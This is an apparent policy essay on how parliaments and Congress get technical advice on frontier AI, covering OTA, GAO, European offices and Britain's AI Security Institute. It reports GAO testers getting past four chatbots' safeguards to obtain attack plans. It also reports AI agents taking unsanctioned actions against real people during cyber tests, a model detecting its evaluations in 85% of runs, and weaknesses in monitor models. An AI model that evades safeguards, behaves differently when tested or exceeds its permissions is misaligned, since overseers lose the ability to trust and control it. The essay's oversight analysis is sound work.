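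On November 30, Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, how Britain would deal with companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, and promised to publish it. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that the committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted that day. As the committee's chair, Byrne has an interest in saying so, and the institute's letter may have influenced Burnham as much as the report did. Still, Byrne's broad question about the government's thinking brought official technical advice into public view.

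The inquiry's clearest probing request was a written one from Byrne on the same subject. In October METR had reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and parts of the public version were blacked out. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused on December 4, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, this time asking to see the full report in confidence.

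This is a step-5 request, since MPs could compare the full report with what Anthropic has said about it. Anthropic has said that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious. Byrne argued that the company's refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair, because anyone worried about the pace of AI development might also want to stop the spread of techniques that accelerate it. But that is a reason not to publish the report, and Byrne was no longer asking for publication. The committee gave Anthropic until December 11 to hand over the report.

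## What can a legislature's own technology office tell it about frontier AI?

If Anthropic gives Byrne's committee the full METR report, MPs will need someone to explain it. Many legislatures have a technology office that does this kind of work. It writes technology assessments, which cover what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. The office doesn't sell AI models or have to defend a minister, so under the cheap-talk model its advice should be easier to believe than a company's. But it learns most of what it knows about frontier AI by reading published work and talking to people, including the companies.

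The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress from 1972 to 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) records the complaints that led to it. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher wanted help to "ask sharper questions, demand more precise answers". Both men were worried about witnesses from federal agencies, and the law that created OTA reflects this. It requires government departments, but not companies, to give OTA information on request.

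### From a request to a report

OTA closed long before anyone built a frontier model, but suppose a committee could have asked it how much these models help people make biological weapons.

Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes how the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) decided whether to take on a study. After informal conversations with OTA staff, a committee chair would make a formal request, usually together with the committee's senior minority member. OTA's board and its director could also start a study, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. Staff then checked whether they had enough people, whether they could provide useful information, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the board decided whether to go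 ahead.

OTA next chose an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. For the weapons study, it might have chosen virologists, AI developers, a police chief and a known skeptic. A panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA did not ask the panel to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions. Not requiring agreement suits a subject like AI, where the disagreements are often the most useful thing to report. For example, readers would not have learned that one of Anthropic's three chemistry experts gave the model zero if the three had been required to settle on one rating.

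OTA's staff ran surveys, workshops and site visits, and commissioned papers from contractors. Two-thirds of its roughly 200 staff were researchers, and it hired about 40% of those researchers temporarily for particular studies. It could therefore have hired a machine learning specialist for a year without offering her a permanent job.

Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) drafted the report, and colleagues and outside experts reviewed it. The director sent the final version to the board, which authorized its release. The requesting committee received the full report and every member of Congress received a summary before the report became public. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own archive from 1995, gives one to two years as the usual time for a comprehensive assessment. The report set out policy options without recommending one, which probably helped it win approval from a board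 that neither party controlled.

OTA produced about 750 publications, or roughly 33 a year. These included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so there were considerably fewer full assessments. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, which Transformer converts to $45 million in today's dollars.

### Clean air and missile defense

OTA's work on air pollution shows what such an office can add to a debate. While Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and early 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report and then provided modeling expertise to the two committees in charge. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, this helped the committees understand what different provisions would do. The modeling may have mattered more than the report, because members could apply it to the bill before them.

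The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made enemies with a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against ballistic missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983. OTA concluded that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis. It also claimed that the study disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile defense program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage replied that the three were themselves unsympathetic to missile defense.

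No country has since built the shield that Reagan described, so OTA's doubts look sound. But in 1984, a member of Congress had no easy way to tell a biased report from an accurate one with an unwelcome conclusion. Legislators would have the same difficulty with a study of an AI company's safety claims, because many of the people best qualified to review it work for a frontier company, used to work for one, or have criticized one in public.

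### Why Congress closed it

The new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Critics made three main complaints about the office, some more convincing than others.

The official reason for closing OTA was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. The complaint was old and did not come only from Republicans. In 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, said he often heard it from colleagues.

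Later events suggest that Packard was mostly wrong. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, and by 2019 it had published 16, less than one a year. After OTA closed, Congress turned to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, for more studies, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. The Academies' work also differs from OTA's, since they usually bring experts together to recommend one course of action. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University has pointed out that many members would rather have a trustworthy account of the choices than be told what to do.

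The complaint about speed was stronger. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, wrote that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Supporters reply that OTA staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way, so a committee did not have to wait for the printed report. This is true, but the early advice helped members who were in contact with the staff more than it helped others.

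Bias is the hardest complaint to settle. Republicans who distrusted OTA could point out that Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence, and that one critic thought its studies followed the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, who sat on its board. But the Heritage paper that attacked the missile defense study also found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of comparable agencies. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, made a more basic criticism: any assessment involves value judgments about what to study and which effects count, and OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity. An AI assessment that covered jobs but left out loss of control would reflect such a judgment, even if everything in it were accurate.

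Some Republicans tried to save the office's work. Amo Houghton, who sat on OTA's board, proposed moving most of it to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. His proposal failed too, but Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still exists, though only in law.

### What Congress has now

GAO's main job is to audit federal agencies, but it has slowly taken over much of OTA's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, which is close to OTA's size when it closed. Between 2019 and early 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments and 53 "Spotlights", two-page summaries that usually take three months to produce. It also published 67 audits, so it spends much of its effort on work that OTA did not do.

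The total of 175 may also overstate what the team can do on AI. Forty-two of its staff have PhDs, but the fields GAO gives as examples are microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. A separate lab of 15 people supports GAO's reporting on AI and other new technologies.

The team's fastest work is informal technical advice. In 2024 it answered more than 90 requests, some within 24 hours. GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills in 2023 and 2024, and worked with one committee for six months on several AI bills before members voted on changes to them. The same service helps members prepare for hearings, which is probably the most useful thing GAO could do for someone about to question an AI executive.

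GAO's published work on AI covers a lot of ground, but little of it concerns companies' safety claims:

| Date | Subject | Main sources or finding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | How federal agencies use generative AI | Lists of uses from 11 agencies, and interviews with officials |
| March 2026 | AI and privacy | White House guidance does not fully address 8 of 10 privacy problems |
| May 2026 | How to measure American competitiveness in AI | Published studies, and interviews and surveys of experts |
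| November 2026 | AI in cyberattacks and cyberdefense | Published studies, interviews and a meeting of experts over several days |

The first of these is GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management* (2025), and the third is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The finding on privacy comes from a summary by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. An earlier GAO assessment from October 2024 did look at how commercial developers train and release their models. GAO warned that the models might be open to attack or give false answers, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*.

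Experts in GAO's November assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), report that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attacking or defending computer systems. So if a witness says that a model's hacking ability is below the company's threshold, a member could ask which criteria the company used, why it chose them, and whether the model would also have passed a competitor's test.

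The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, including a long one in June 2025 that compared American and foreign approaches to regulating AI. A report like this helps fill gaps in members' knowledge, but the service has no special access to AI companies' models or records.

The technology office's director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that the office had tested six language models for its own use and that none had summarized bills accurately enough. The test measured how useful the models were to one employer and has no bearing on whether they are safe. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing which models the office tested and what counted as a failure.

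Outsiders can rarely tell whether advice from either office reaches a hearing. Donfried assured members that "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." This confidentiality lets a senator admit not knowing what a system card is, but it also prevents the public from tracing a good question to the analyst who suggested it. When the source of a question is visible, it is often a company's own work, as with Neal Dunn's questions to Anthropic about blackmail.

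### GAO tests the chatbots

In spring 2026 GAO went beyond reading and interviews by covertly testing the four most-used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a different report from the one on competitiveness with the same main title, describes how investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tried to get a workable plan from it.

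Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past the safeguards of all four with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were realistic. GAO's online summary adds that the platforms had put together existing information in hours rather than weeks or months.

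GAO had done something similar for a 2023 report, when it bought 12 brands of prenatal supplement and had a laboratory test them. Eleven did not fully match their labels. GAO did not need the maker's permission in either case, because anyone can get the product. This method gets around the access gap, but only for products on sale. GAO could not have used it to test the unreleased OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare site.

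The investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. A single run would be almost worthless as evidence that a safeguard works, since even fifty clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 5.8%. It is much better evidence that a safeguard can fail. Suppose that all four platforms had the same true chance $p$ of giving in to a determined tester. The chance of four successes in four attempts would be $p^4$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

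$$p=0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.47$$

If all four platforms shared the same failure rate, the result would rule out any rate below about 47% by the same 95% standard. That is a strong assumption, because the platforms differ and two faced a different scenario from the other two. For any single platform, one success in one attempt rules out only rates below 5%.

Given all this, an executive could no longer tell Congress that the company's safeguards reliably prevent this kind of misuse. The company could still argue that the safeguards are worth having because they may stop many people who are less patient or less skilled than GAO's investigators. A test that doesn't include such people can't measure that.

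The report has two weaknesses as a source of questions. GAO labeled the platforms A to D and did not disclose which was which, to make its work harder to misuse, so a member can't ask Google about Gemini's result. The results are also old. GAO ran the tests in the spring, and by the time it published the report on November 18, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

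A member can get around both problems by questioning the companies. GAO shared its findings with companies that requested them, so a member could ask each company whether it requested them, what it changed as a result, and how its current model did when somebody repeated the test. The last is a step-4 question, and a member needs only the report's summary to ask it.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to run the tests on four companies' products. She belongs to the minority party and did not need to be a committee chair to get them done. There has been little chance to use the results so far, and no frontier developer is due at the next scheduled hearing.

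### Four European offices

European parliaments kept their technology offices. Members of parliament sit on the governing bodies of the four best-known ones, which are all much smaller than OTA was. The four differ mostly in who writes their reports.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who writes | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (Britain) | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Its own advisers, and doctoral students on short placements | Briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review |
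| TAB (Germany) | The Bundestag's research committee | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under contract | Long reports, often of more than 100 pages |
| OPECST (France) | The leadership and committees of both chambers, and its own members | Deputies and senators, with staff support | Reports based largely on hearings, and four-page notes |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members | Mostly outside research organizations | Commissioned studies and short briefings |

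The most unusual arrangement is France's OPECST, which consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators. The members who lead a study interview the experts themselves. Their report may be less expert than one by specialists, and their political careers may influence it. But they learn the subject by doing the study, whereas a German member has to learn it by reading a report, even if that report is better. Knowing the subject is a real advantage if a member later has to question an AI company.

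TAB and STOA can hire subject experts, as OTA did with its temporary staff, but they have to make sure these researchers don't depend on the industry they are studying. That is difficult in AI because so much of the expertise is in the companies. POST's briefings are the easiest to finish before a hearing. In a few pages, they can explain what an evaluation is, but they have little room to cover the weaknesses of a particular one.

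OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 allows a rough comparison of how quickly these offices respond. TAB delivered a study of ChatGPT about six months later, according to Transformer, which counts it among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI. TAB wrote it as a background paper, a quicker format than its full assessments. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023, about a year after the launch. In November 2024, two years after the launch, three members of OPECST published a report on AI after ChatGPT.

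The offices may not have started at the same time, and the French report could cover about 18 more months of developments than the German study by TAB. TAB's study still shows that a parliamentary office can respond within months if it gives up its usual format. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the study came out.

None of these methods gives an office a company's unpublished test results. The office's staff can ask for them in an interview, but the company can decline.

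### Can a study keep up with the models?

The table below assumes that a company releases a major model every four months, which keeps the arithmetic easy. A faster or slower pace would change the last column in proportion.

| Product | Time it takes | New models in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| OTA assessment | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 |
| GAO's 2025 report on federal use of generative AI | About 13 months | 3 or 4 |
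| GAO's covert tests, from testing to release | About 7 months | 1 or 2 |
| TAB's ChatGPT study, from the product's launch | About 6 months | 1 or 2 |
| GAO Spotlight | About 3 months | 0 or 1 |
| GAO advice to a member's office | From 24 hours | Usually 0 |

The 13 months run from the project's start in June 2024 to GAO's publication date in July 2025. The start date comes from *Federal Use of Generative AI*, an entry in EPTA's project list, which technology offices share.

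A full assessment of how dangerous a particular model is would be out of date before the board approved it. The fastest products are timely but less thorough. An adviser with 24 hours can read a system card and suggest some questions, but can't run a workshop, hire a contractor or wait for outside reviewers.

But some parts of an assessment go out of date faster than others. A model's score on a virology test may be obsolete in four months. An explanation of why a committee can learn little about a dangerous capability from a test run with safeguards on, or of why fifty clean trials prove so little, will be much the same in five years. OTA's slow method would suit a study of how companies test their models and what counts as good evidence. GAO or a committee's own staff could then apply the study to each new system card in a few days. The long review would be worthwhile because a mistake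 in the study would affect every hearing that relied on it.

Congress would have to request such a study before it needed one, and legislatures are not very good at planning ahead. A committee chair worried about a model released last week, for example, will want a report on that model.

### Should Congress bring OTA back?

Supporters of reviving OTA say that Congress has lacked a single trusted source of technical advice since 1995. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, then chair of the House science committee, made this case at a hearing in December 2019 and added that GAO was still "far from filling the gap" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Experts Needed*, 2020, hearing transcript). The committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas, replied that people tended to remember OTA too favorably, and recalled that many in his party had thought it biased and duplicative.

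In 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million on reviving OTA, but the final spending law left the money out. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government on management, recommended expanding GAO's team and appointing a science adviser for Congress, but it did not evaluate bringing OTA back. Michael McCord, a member of the Academy's panel, told the hearing that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea. But he said Congress had chosen not to do it for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether support for a new office would last.

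Those doubts are reasonable, and the case for revival is weaker now than in 2019 because GAO's team has more than tripled since then. A new OTA would also be expensive. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who argued for rebuilding a version of it in 2018, now thinks an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year. He also says it would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less. A new office would also compete with GAO for the few people who understand frontier AI and will accept a government salary.

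The best argument for a new OTA in the case of AI is its board's bipartisan subpoena power, though supporters seldom make this argument. The 1972 law lets the Technology Assessment Board subpoena witnesses and documents if a majority of its 13 members agree. One member, the director, has no vote, so at least seven of the 12 legislators have to agree, and neither party could use the power alone. A company that received such a subpoena would find it harder to call the request a partisan attack.

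The law also lets the board keep material confidential on the same grounds as the Freedom of Information Act, which include trade secrets. An OTA analyst could therefore read a document like the unredacted METR report and tell members whether the public version was misleading, without publishing the techniques that Anthropic wants to protect. Congressional committees can already issue subpoenas, but few have staff who could interpret test records.

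The same even split could deadlock the board. A subpoena would fail if all six Republicans or all six Democrats opposed it, and AI companies lobby both parties. GAO did not need such a vote to test the chatbots.

The 1972 law is less useful for testing models. A subpoena for documents could produce the records of an evaluation, but it would probably not require a company to let OTA run the model. Congress also barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. OTA could pay an outside evaluator to test a model, but the evaluator would still need the company's permission if the model was not yet on sale.

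## Can a government AI safety institute advise the legislature?

A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets that permission. It has no product to sell, and it has found faults in models early enough for companies to fix them before launch. It would be an excellent adviser to an MP preparing to question Anthropic or OpenAI, but it works for ministers, and MPs have sometimes struggled to find out even which companies give it access to their models.

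### What the institute does

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its ministerial statement on the change, the government said that the team's work did not center on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The institute can therefore help an MP with a question about a virology test, but probably not with one about software that rejects job applicants unfairly.

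The institute tests models before and after release. A written answer from October 2025 describes this as "voluntary collaboration" with the companies and gives the total as over 30 models since 2023. An answer from spring 2026 gives the same total, so either the institute had tested very few models in between or nobody had updated the figure. An MP would learn more by asking for a list of the tested models, with test dates.

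The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. It has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones at hacking. The gap was four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It has also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*, statement to the House of Commons). That is a factor of $2^{12/5}\approx 5.3$ a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

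Results like these help a committee put a company's claims in context. If an executive describes a new model as a modest improvement at hacking, a member can ask how it compares with the trend in AISI's results. The results are less useful for checking a claim about one model's safeguards, because details of a weakness go to the company that has to fix it, and publishing them could help people exploit it.

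The institute competes with frontier AI companies for specialists. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. In its 2025 job advertisements, it offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance, which is generous for the civil service but low for a frontier company.

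The pay gap could affect the advice as well as recruitment, because a tester who hopes to join a frontier company has some reason not to annoy it. There is no evidence that this has changed a finding. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a similar concern about ARIA, a state research funding agency. She asked how the government had assessed conflicts of interest before it let Matt Clifford remain ARIA's chair while taking a senior job at Anthropic.

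### Who directs it

AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, because the minister for AI now works in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Either way, AISI is part of the government and its staff are civil servants. Under Cabinet Office guidance, usually called the Osmotherly rules, civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. They are also expected to keep their advice to ministers private.

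This makes some of the institute's public statements hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on October 12, the day before its director testified to MPs. The institute wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". An MP can't tell from the text whether that position is the technical judgment of people who have tested these models for three years or government policy that they had to follow whatever they thought.

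Ministers also have their own aims. In July 2026 the AI minister told MPs that most of the government's focus was on getting people to adopt AI, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A government with that aim would presumably want the public to feel reassured about the technology. In the cheap-talk model, a biased intermediary like this makes a message less informative, even if the expert who wrote it had no bias.

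Information from the AI Security Institute usually reaches Parliament through a minister. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle, the responsible minister, promised to keep both Houses up to date on the institute's work. In a statement on September 7, 2026, for example, Narayan told MPs about that summer's incidents with AI agents, including one in the institute's own tests.

The institute had already disclosed that incident. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute announced on August 4 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures. The minister's statement came 34 days later, though Parliament was probably in recess for much of that time. AISI deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing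 fact about itself. But Parliament now also has to question AISI about the incident, and AISI has as much of a stake in the answers as a company would.

### What MPs have been able to find out

The institute's access to models was already in doubt six months after it opened. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* covers a May 2024 report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Members were worried by Politico reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* explains that they asked the next government to name any company that had refused, in breach of what it had agreed at the November 2023 summit.

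The disclosure models imply that a public list would turn a missing name into bad news and so give a reluctant company a reason to cooperate. The government did not adopt this approach. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied in writing on January 14 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The question was about models that were already public, whereas secrecy makes sense for tests in progress, because disclosing them could reveal when a company plans to launch.

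Ministers have been more forthcoming at other times. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, one praised the institute for engaging with all the frontier companies. In June, another told the Lords that the institute had tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos before launch. By September, the Cabinet Office was volunteering that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But ministers choose when to disclose this information. As long as they sometimes refuse to comment on access that the institute did get, MPs can learn little from a refusal.

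Getting a meeting with the institute was also difficult. On September 7, the day of Narayan's statement, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July request unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee wanted to meet for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The date the institute eventually offered fell during the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a better date and copied the letter to the minister.

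The summer recess and the incident in AISI's tests may explain some of the delay. Still, another government technical body responded faster that summer. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI on June 25 (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and the Centre's reply is dated July 16, three weeks later (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, because answering a letter is easier than finding a date for a meeting.

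De Zoete testified in public on October 13, about three months after the July request. He shared the last hour with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant, and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department. An equal split would have given him 20 minutes. This format suited a session on the government's plans but left little time to go through three years of test results.

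Members may have learned as much about testing from the first panel that afternoon, which included Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. He could describe how such tests work and where they fall short without speaking for a minister, though he presumably couldn't share what companies had told AISI in confidence.

### A disputed warning in June

*Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a House of Lords discussion on June 16, 2026 about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government had intervened to restrict them. One peer said Washington had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister confirmed that the models were by then unavailable worldwide.

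Another peer said that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The peer asked whether the government would give AISI legal power to delay or prevent a dangerous launch. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised British companies on protecting themselves. The minister did not confirm or deny that AISI had found these weaknesses, or say whether Anthropic had fixed them.

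Neither speaker cited a document from AISI or Anthropic, so the exchange doesn't establish what happened. The first half of the claim is easy to believe, because skilled testers usually find a way past a safeguard, as GAO's investigators did with four chatbots. The more serious accusation is that Anthropic launched the model "regardless". Anthropic may have repaired the weaknesses before launch, decided that its other protections were enough, or run out of time. The government's written answers state that AISI's findings lead to changes in models before release, but a company can make several changes and still leave a weakness unfixed.

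To settle this, Parliament would need to know when AISI reported the weaknesses, what Anthropic changed, and whether AISI tested the final version again. A minister may decline to answer for the institute, but members can also ask the company, which does not need a minister's permission to reply. On October 13 they asked the four companies how they worked with AISI, which is a step-3 question. A step-4 question would have been "Which of AISI's findings had you not fixed on launch day?" An MP could ask that without having seen any of the findings.

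### The letter of November 29

The institute addressed its most influential advice of 2026 to the prime minister, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its two directors signed the letter, and the institute posted it. Burnham received it on a Sunday and the next day read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees.

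In the first, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In the second, it wrote that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain about this. The four-page AI Security Institute (2026) letter went online at 3:24 that afternoon.

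MPs therefore heard the advice within a day, a much shorter delay than over the July meeting. But when Byrne asked his question, only the witness had read the letter, so nobody on the committee could point to a third passage that Burnham had left out or ask what the institute was uncertain about.

When legislators hear advice secondhand, news coverage can also misattribute it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the committee's transcript, those words come after the quotation ends, so they are Burnham's own comment. He didn't misquote anyone, but within hours his comment was reported as the institute's finding.

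The letter also looks like part of a planned announcement. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was written. He told MPs at the start of the session that he had something significant to say about AI, and he had four principles ready, including one that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. Parliament received the institute's analysis because it supported something the prime minister wanted to say, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong. MPs have no way of knowing whether AISI has written other letters that were less convenient.

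The full text covered much more than the two passages. The most detailed summary is on a German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). The blog is strongly opinionated about the letter, so its figures need some caution. Several of them originally came from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI now leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

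A committee could also have immediately used the figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged around 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people read about 50. If 1% of the flagged transcripts showed real misconduct, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. Anthropic's staff presumably read the most alarming transcripts first, which would improve the odds of finding misconduct. A member could ask Anthropic how it chooses which ones to read.

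The blog also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This weakens the institute's own evidence as well as the companies'. Out of 50 clean trials, Astra would have failed to notice the test in only seven or eight. Seven clean trials are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a failure rate of up to

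$$1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 0.35$$

A model that notices it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, so the other 43 trials still provide some evidence. But an MP who hears that a model passed a government test of its behaviour should ask how often the model noticed it was being tested.

When Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, but it missed 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning contained excuses that led Astra to miss violations. A company that reassures a committee by saying "we monitor the model's reasoning" has not shown that this improves its monitoring.

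In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, AISI judged overall that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be good enough for much more capable systems. A company witness could dispute that, but would have to produce some evidence. Burnham also sent the Liaison Committee his own two-page letter that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

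### Should the institute have a legal right to test?

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of legal powers over model access as the second of ten gaps. It calls AISI's work invaluable but notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee also stresses that AISI is not a regulator.

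The government disagrees about the remedy. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Most frontier companies are American or Chinese, and the committee accepts in its report that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

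Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. Britain is a medium-sized market, and a company facing an expensive rule there could launch late or not at all. But that risk depends on the rule. OpenAI has published a framework to show how it complies with Californian and European requirements, so a legal duty does not automatically drive a company away. Letting AISI run a model for a few weeks before launch would cost far less than redesigning the model. The risk would be greater if AISI could also block the launch.

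In June, the US government restricted Fable and Mythos, and the models became unavailable. A right of access under British law would not have helped AISI test them, because the US government had told their maker to withhold them. But AISI had already tested both models under the voluntary arrangement.

Supporters of that arrangement also argue that it gives the institute deeper access than a law could. A law can require a company to hand over a model and some documents, but it is harder to write one that makes engineers explain which test results surprised them, supply a version of the model without safeguards, or answer questions outside working hours. A company that expects everything it shares to be used in an enforcement case will have its lawyers check each reply. The minister in the June exchange said that AISI had early access because developers respected it.

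But an institute that relies on companies' goodwill can lose its access at any time, which gives it a reason to phrase its criticisms gently and avoid embarrassing a company in front of MPs. AISI also does joint research with Google DeepMind, one of the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, think its operating model, which depends on early access, is under threat. The companies whose models most need testing may also be the least willing to volunteer, even if the institute has good relations with the others.

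A legal minimum would answer most of these objections. The law could require companies to provide the model and their test records, and leave anything further voluntary. Companies that now give AISI more than the minimum might cut back, but they would have little reason to if their engineers find the tests useful, as the government says they do.

Any power to punish companies or stop a launch should probably go to a separate regulator. British aviation works roughly like this. Accident investigators find out what went wrong without assigning blame, and a different authority regulates airlines, so pilots have less to fear from being candid. Parliament would have to decide what AISI must tell the AI regulator. Companies would be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator if AISI passed on everything it learned, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might approve a launch that AISI's staff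 knew to be dangerous. As a compromise, Parliament could require AISI to pass on only evidence of severe risk, though someone would have to define "severe".

A reporting duty might help MPs who want advice more than the right of access would. A short clause could require the institute to tell Parliament each quarter which models it had tested before release, which companies had refused testing, and how many serious findings were unresolved at launch. The report would not need to describe any weakness. It would have answered the question from January 2026 and resolved much of the dispute in June.

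### The American and European bodies

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It too relies on companies' consent. Congress has not established it in law, so an administration can easily rename or redirect it. In October AISI referred to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently CAISI under a new name.

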